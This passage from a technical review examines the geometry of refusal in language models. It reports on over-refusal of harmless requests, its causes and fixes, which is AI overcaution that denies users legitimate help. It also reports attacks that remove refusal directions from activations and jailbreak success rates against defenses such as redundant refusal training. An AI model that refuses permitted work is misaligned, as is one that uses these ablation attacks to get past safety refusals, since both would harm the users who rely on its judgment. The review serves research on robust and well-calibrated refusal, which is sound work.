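The number of removals needed also depends on which layers the attacker searches. Merchan and colleagues normally ignored directions from the last fifth of the layers. They also tested a method that trains a model to bring the harmful and harmless means closer together while keeping its predictions close to the original's. That model needed 11 removals under the usual rule but three when the search covered every layer, while the original model went from four removals to more than 20. Each search picks the direction that looks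 best at every step, so having more directions to choose from can lead to a less effective sequence of removals.

ReFAT showed no advantage in a shorter and more closely matched comparison. With one direction removed, the model trained with ReFAT refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 98% after ordinary training.

### Building redundancy on purpose

Coalson and Hong tried to create several refusal mechanisms directly. Their method uses gradients to find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, then trains the model to refuse without it. Each later round finds another direction and trains the model to refuse with all the directions found so far removed. The model's predictions on harmless requests have to stay close to the original model's.

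After ten rounds of training on Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a second version, each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could go back to using earlier ones. Removing all ten of that version's directions raised attack success to 97%. Finding many directions that influence refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them can replace the others.

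However, the redundant model had been trained to refuse without those same ten directions. A stricter test would search the finished model for new directions, as Merchan and colleagues did. The last five directions were also nearly absent from the model's activations on ordinary and jailbreak prompts, so the result doesn't mean that refusal has ten active dimensions.

Coalson and Hong also tested whether redundancy protects against jailbreak prompts. Across five models and six attacks, the attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against their method and 2.1% against latent adversarial training, a difference that could be due to chance. Latent adversarial training doesn't deliberately build redundancy, and it appeared to concentrate refusal in Llama-2-7B. Redundancy therefore doesn't seem necessary for resisting jailbreak prompts.

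Redundancy may still help. On Gemma 2 2B, removing all earlier directions during training led to about a fifth as many successful jailbreaks as removing only the newest. Across the four attacks in this test, the average success rate was 54.8% for the undefended model and between 1 and 2% with the full method, so it must have been roughly 6 to 8% when only the newest direction was removed. Most of the improvement came from training the model to refuse under ablation at all, and redundancy accounted for a smaller further gain. Redundancy matters more directly against an attacker who can edit the activations, because refusal can survive the removal of a set of directions only if the model has another way to produce it.

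## Does compression make models refuse harmless requests?

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct replied "I can't help you with that" when asked how to smash an exam. Over-refusal tends to rise with refusal in general. Steering towards refusal increased both in the models that Joad and colleagues studied, and R2D2 initially refused every safe prompt. If training compresses harmful requests into a few directions, those directions may be too coarse to distinguish a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous.

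### How a coarse direction catches harmless requests

Suppose one coordinate of the activation measures how alarming a request's wording is, and another measures how harmful its purpose is. Ordinary requests lie at (0, 0), harmful ones at (4, 2), and harmless ones with alarming words at (4, 0). The refusal direction is $r = (4, 2)$, so the scores $r^\top x$ are 0, 20 and 16 respectively. If the model refuses requests that score above 10, halfway between ordinary and harmful requests, it also refuses the harmless ones with alarming words.

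The refusal direction is coarse because ordinary and harmful requests differ in wording as well as purpose. Having only one dimension isn't the problem here, since the single direction (0, 1) would separate all the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

Tighter clusters could increase or reduce over-refusal, depending on which side of the boundary the harmless requests are centered. The alarming but harmless requests are centered about 1.3 units into the refusal side. If their scatter is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the model still answers about 9% of them, but it answers almost none if the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1. If they were centered at (2, 0) instead, just on the harmless side, the same tightening would reduce refusals from 33% to nearly zero.

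*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusal training attaches refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests. GPT-4o rewrote harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. A Llama 3 model stripped of its earlier safety training refused 4% of the rewritten requests. After refusal training that put a fifth of the weight on harmful examples and the rest on harmless ones, it refused 71%. The trained model also refused 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped details such as the cabinet.

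The model's refusals depended heavily on the choice of harmless training examples. When trained with about 22,000 general examples, it refused 96% of school mathematics problems. With 248 examples built from the rewritten requests, it refused 1% of those problems. But it still refused 59% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, and attacks on one harmful benchmark succeeded 8% of the time instead of 1%.

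### Is safety data more repetitive?

The most direct case that compression causes over-refusal comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. They suggest that repetitive refusals distort a model's activations, which then makes it refuse too much. They first compared the replies in three safety datasets with those in a general one, using about 100,000 replies from each. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use of words:

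$$H_1=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of token $i$. They also counted distinct word pairs as a share of all word pairs.

| Dataset | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 0.048 |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 0.103 |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 0.152 |
| Tülu 3, general part | 12.05 | 0.205 |

If the entropy is in bits, 9.18 corresponds to about 580 equally common tokens and 12.05 to about 4,200. The abstract compares the general data with only WildJailbreak, the least varied of the three safety datasets. The introduction gives nearly the same figures as averages over all three, but the true averages are 10.1 and 0.10. Some of the general data's variety comes from other languages, since its most common phrases include the Spanish "sin embargo" and "por ejemplo". The replies in every safety dataset are less varied than the general data on both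 measures, but the typical gap is smaller than in the headline figures.

### What did the variance method measure?

Liu and colleagues developed a method called FlowLens to track the effect on activations. It takes the activation of each prompt's final token at every layer, puts the activations from all layers into one matrix, subtracts the mean, and finds the main directions of variation. They estimated the data's intrinsic dimension at 2.98 from the distances between neighbouring points, so they kept three directions.

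They then trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 100,000 examples each, with different shares of safety data. For each version, they calculated an alignment score,

$$\big|\langle v_3^{\text{model}},\,v_3^{\text{reference}}\rangle\big| ,$$

where $v_3$ is the third main direction and the reference is the version trained without safety data. They measured false refusals on XSTest.

| Share of safety data (%) | Alignment score | False refusals (%) |
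|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 63 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 79 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 84 |
| 60 | 0.84 | 82 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 85 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 97 |

The original table lists false-refusal rates from 0.63 to 0.97 under a heading that gives the unit as per cent. These must be fractions, because the abstract reports a rise from 63% to 84%. The caption also calls them the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts, which isn't what a false-refusal rate usually means.

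The version trained without safety data already refused 63% of harmless prompts, so safety data can't explain most of the problem. That rate is surprisingly high, and the general data may have contained refusals, or the test may have counted other poor replies as refusals. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the team's main comparison, in which a model of the same size scored 0.51 on XSTest after training on the full Tülu 3 mixture, about a tenth of which is safety data. If that score is the share of harmless prompts answered, the model refused 49%, while the version above with 10% safety data refused 74%.

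The alignment score measures how far one direction has rotated, so it doesn't measure concentration either. If the three main directions hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance, all three could rotate and lower the score without changing those shares. The first direction could also grow to hold 90% without rotating, and the score would stay at 1. The text describes a steady rise in variance along the third direction, but the table contains no variances.

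FlowLens may also pick up differences between layers more than differences between prompts. Liu and colleagues found that the average activation length grew from about 9 in the first layer to 942 in the last. When activations from all layers are combined in one matrix, differences between early and late layers can dominate the main directions, and the points in the team's plots do line up by layer.

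Across all eleven versions, the alignment score and the false-refusal rate have a correlation of −0.94. But the score correlates even more strongly with the share of safety data (−0.97), so the safety data could be changing both the score and the refusal rate without one affecting the other. Each version was trained on the same number of examples, so more safety data also meant fewer ordinary questions with helpful answers. The last version was trained only on safety data, which is enough to explain, without geometry, why it refuses nearly everything.

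### Does the variance loss reduce concentration?

Liu and colleagues added a term to the training loss, which they call Variance Concentration Loss. It uses the singular values $\sigma_j$ of the centred activations from a range of middle layers:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{VCL}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{VCL}}=-\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

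The fraction is the share of variance in the $k$ strongest directions. The abstract calls the new term a penalty on excessive concentration, but the term rewards concentration because it has a minus sign and the team tested only positive values of $\gamma$. If the share rises from 60% to 90%, the term falls from −0.6 to −0.9, which reduces the loss that training minimizes. The section that introduces the formula contradicts the abstract by saying that the term encourages variance to concentrate in a few directions.

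With the new term, the 1-billion-parameter model's XSTest score rose from 0.51 to 0.86, the reported 35-percentage-point gain. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 33 points. Scores on general tests hardly changed. According to the introduction, the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts, but that figure doesn't appear in the results tables, where the smaller model's four safety scores range from 0.84 to 1.00.

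If the team trained with the formula as printed, over-refusal fell when training rewarded concentration, the opposite of what their explanation predicts. If the minus sign is a misprint, the result fits their explanation better, but the term acts on activations for all training examples, not just the harmful ones. Training the same model with each sign and reporting the share of variance afterwards would settle the question.

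### Repetition or overlap?

Better evidence suggests that repetition increases over-refusal, although it doesn't involve activations. In Kim and Kim's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of harmless XSTest prompts when every refusal it had learned began with the same statement. It answered 55% when trained with 15 different statements and 71% when trained with explanations alone. All three versions answered 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. When "Thank you for asking!" replaced the refusal statement, the model answered 44% of the harmless prompts, so a repeated opening seems to increase over-refusal even when it has nothing to do with refusing.

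This fits Labunets's finding that varied openings raise stable rank. But a repeated opening could also be a simple label that the model learns to attach to alarming words, whether or not the activations become compressed.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, propose that the cause is instead an overlap, present before safety training, between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. They estimated how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's predictions for another, using 25 prompts of each kind. The influence between the two kinds was high from the start and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. Teaching the model to refuse one kind therefore also taught it to refuse the other.

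Their remedy is an extra stage before safety training that pulls the activations for harmful requests together, does the same for harmless requests, and pushes the two groups apart. With this stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that the stage did not use, compared with 34% without it. Its safety score fell from 95% to 94%. The stage should make the harmful cluster tighter, though the team did not report its spread. If it does, a model can have a tight harmful cluster and still refuse fewer harmless requests, as long as those requests lie outside the cluster.

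Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, connect overlap with concentration. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from harmful examples with refusals. For a harmless prompt, let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients for a refusal and a helpful answer. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $-\bar g$ changes the model's preference for refusing that prompt, measured as a difference in log-probabilities, by about

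$$\eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}})^\top\bar g .$$

Overlap determines the sign of this change. Concentration can make the change larger, because similar gradients add up while unrelated ones mostly cancel. The average of 200 gradients of length 1 has length 0.71 if each pair has a cosine of 0.5, but 0.07 if they are all perpendicular.

Chen and colleagues found the ten strongest directions of the harmful gradients, then removed those directions from the updates for harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Llama-2-13B trained this way answered 70% of hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 59% after ordinary training on the same kinds of examples. The harmful gradients stayed as concentrated as before, so the gain came from changing how harmless examples interact with those directions, not from spreading refusal over more directions.

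### Does over-refusal have its own directions?

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared over-refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted a refusal as over-refusal when the task was harmless but the text was sensitive, such as a request to classify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" They derived a direction for each task by comparing refused and answered requests, then compared these directions with the one for harmful requests.

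The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. Activations for refused harmless requests were close to those for answered requests from the same task and didn't cluster near those for harmful requests. It also took more components to explain 80% of their variance. The number of components describes how the activations vary, but doesn't show how many directions control over-refusal.

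Maskey and colleagues then extended the study to more tasks and two more models. In Llama, the best single direction accounted for 47% of the set of over-refusal directions and 80% of the set of harmful-refusal directions. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (75% and 79%) and Gemma-3-4B (67% and 74%). The cosine similarity between the two kinds of refusal was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. The evidence for a separate over-refusal subspace is therefore strong only in Llama.

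Sampling noise could explain part of the difference even there. In the original data, all 48 over-refusals came from two tasks, and in the larger set most tasks with a usable number had only 11 to 18 over-refusals. Suppose two tasks share the same refusal direction in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in each dimension, and researchers estimate it separately for each task from 20 refused and 32 answered requests. The two estimates would have a cosine of about 0.75 if refusal shifts the mean by 5 units, but only about 0.33 if it shifts the mean by 2. Over-refusal shifts activations much less than harmful refusal does, so its estimated directions would vary more across tasks even if the true direction were the same.

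### Can editing one direction fix it?

Ablating the harmful-refusal direction in Llama lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it also lowered correct refusals from 65% to 20%. The harmful-refusal and over-refusal directions have a cosine of 0.41, so ablating one should leave $1-0.41^2$, or 83%, of a signal along the other. Yet more than half of the over-refusals stopped, so they seem to depend on the harmful-refusal direction more than the cosine suggests. They may also have been close to the boundary between refusing and complying already.

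Maskey and colleagues also tried an earlier method that steers differently for each task. It removed all the over-refusals, but the model also lost more than half of its correct refusals, which fell to 30%. This is still a better tradeoff than ablating one direction everywhere.

A single edit can be more selective if it avoids what the two directions share. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed a false-refusal direction $w$ from harmless prompts that a model refuses. They then obtained a direction $w'$ by removing the part of $w$ shared with the harmful-refusal direction $v$, much as Park and colleagues removed general harm from their category directions.

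The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-2-7B answered after they ablated each direction.

| Direction ablated | Harmful prompts | Hard OR-Bench prompts | XSTest harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| Harmful refusal, $v$ | 93.0 | 100 | 93.0 |
| False refusal, $w$ | 46.1 | 100 | 90.0 |
| False refusal without the shared part, $w'$ | 3.1 | 65.6 | 57.6 |

Ablating $w'$ kept nearly all the correct refusals and stopped many false ones, so over-refusal in this model doesn't depend only on the harmful-refusal direction. But ablating $w'$ left more false refusals than ablating $w$ did, probably because some of them depend on the shared part. The method helped less in larger models such as Llama-2-70B, which answered 31% of the hard OR-Bench prompts after the edit, up from 5%.

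Wang, Hu and colleagues also made the trade-off adjustable by subtracting only a fraction of the shared part. Subtracting less removes more false refusals, but also more of the signal that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Training can use the refusal direction without deleting it. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) introduces ACTOR, a training method that adjusts the weights of one layer and uses the refusal direction to set the size of each change. When Chen and colleagues compared methods on Llama-2-7B, ACTOR raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered from 26% to 75%, and ablating $w'$ raised it to 68%. Both lowered the score on a set of harmful requests from 96% to 95%.
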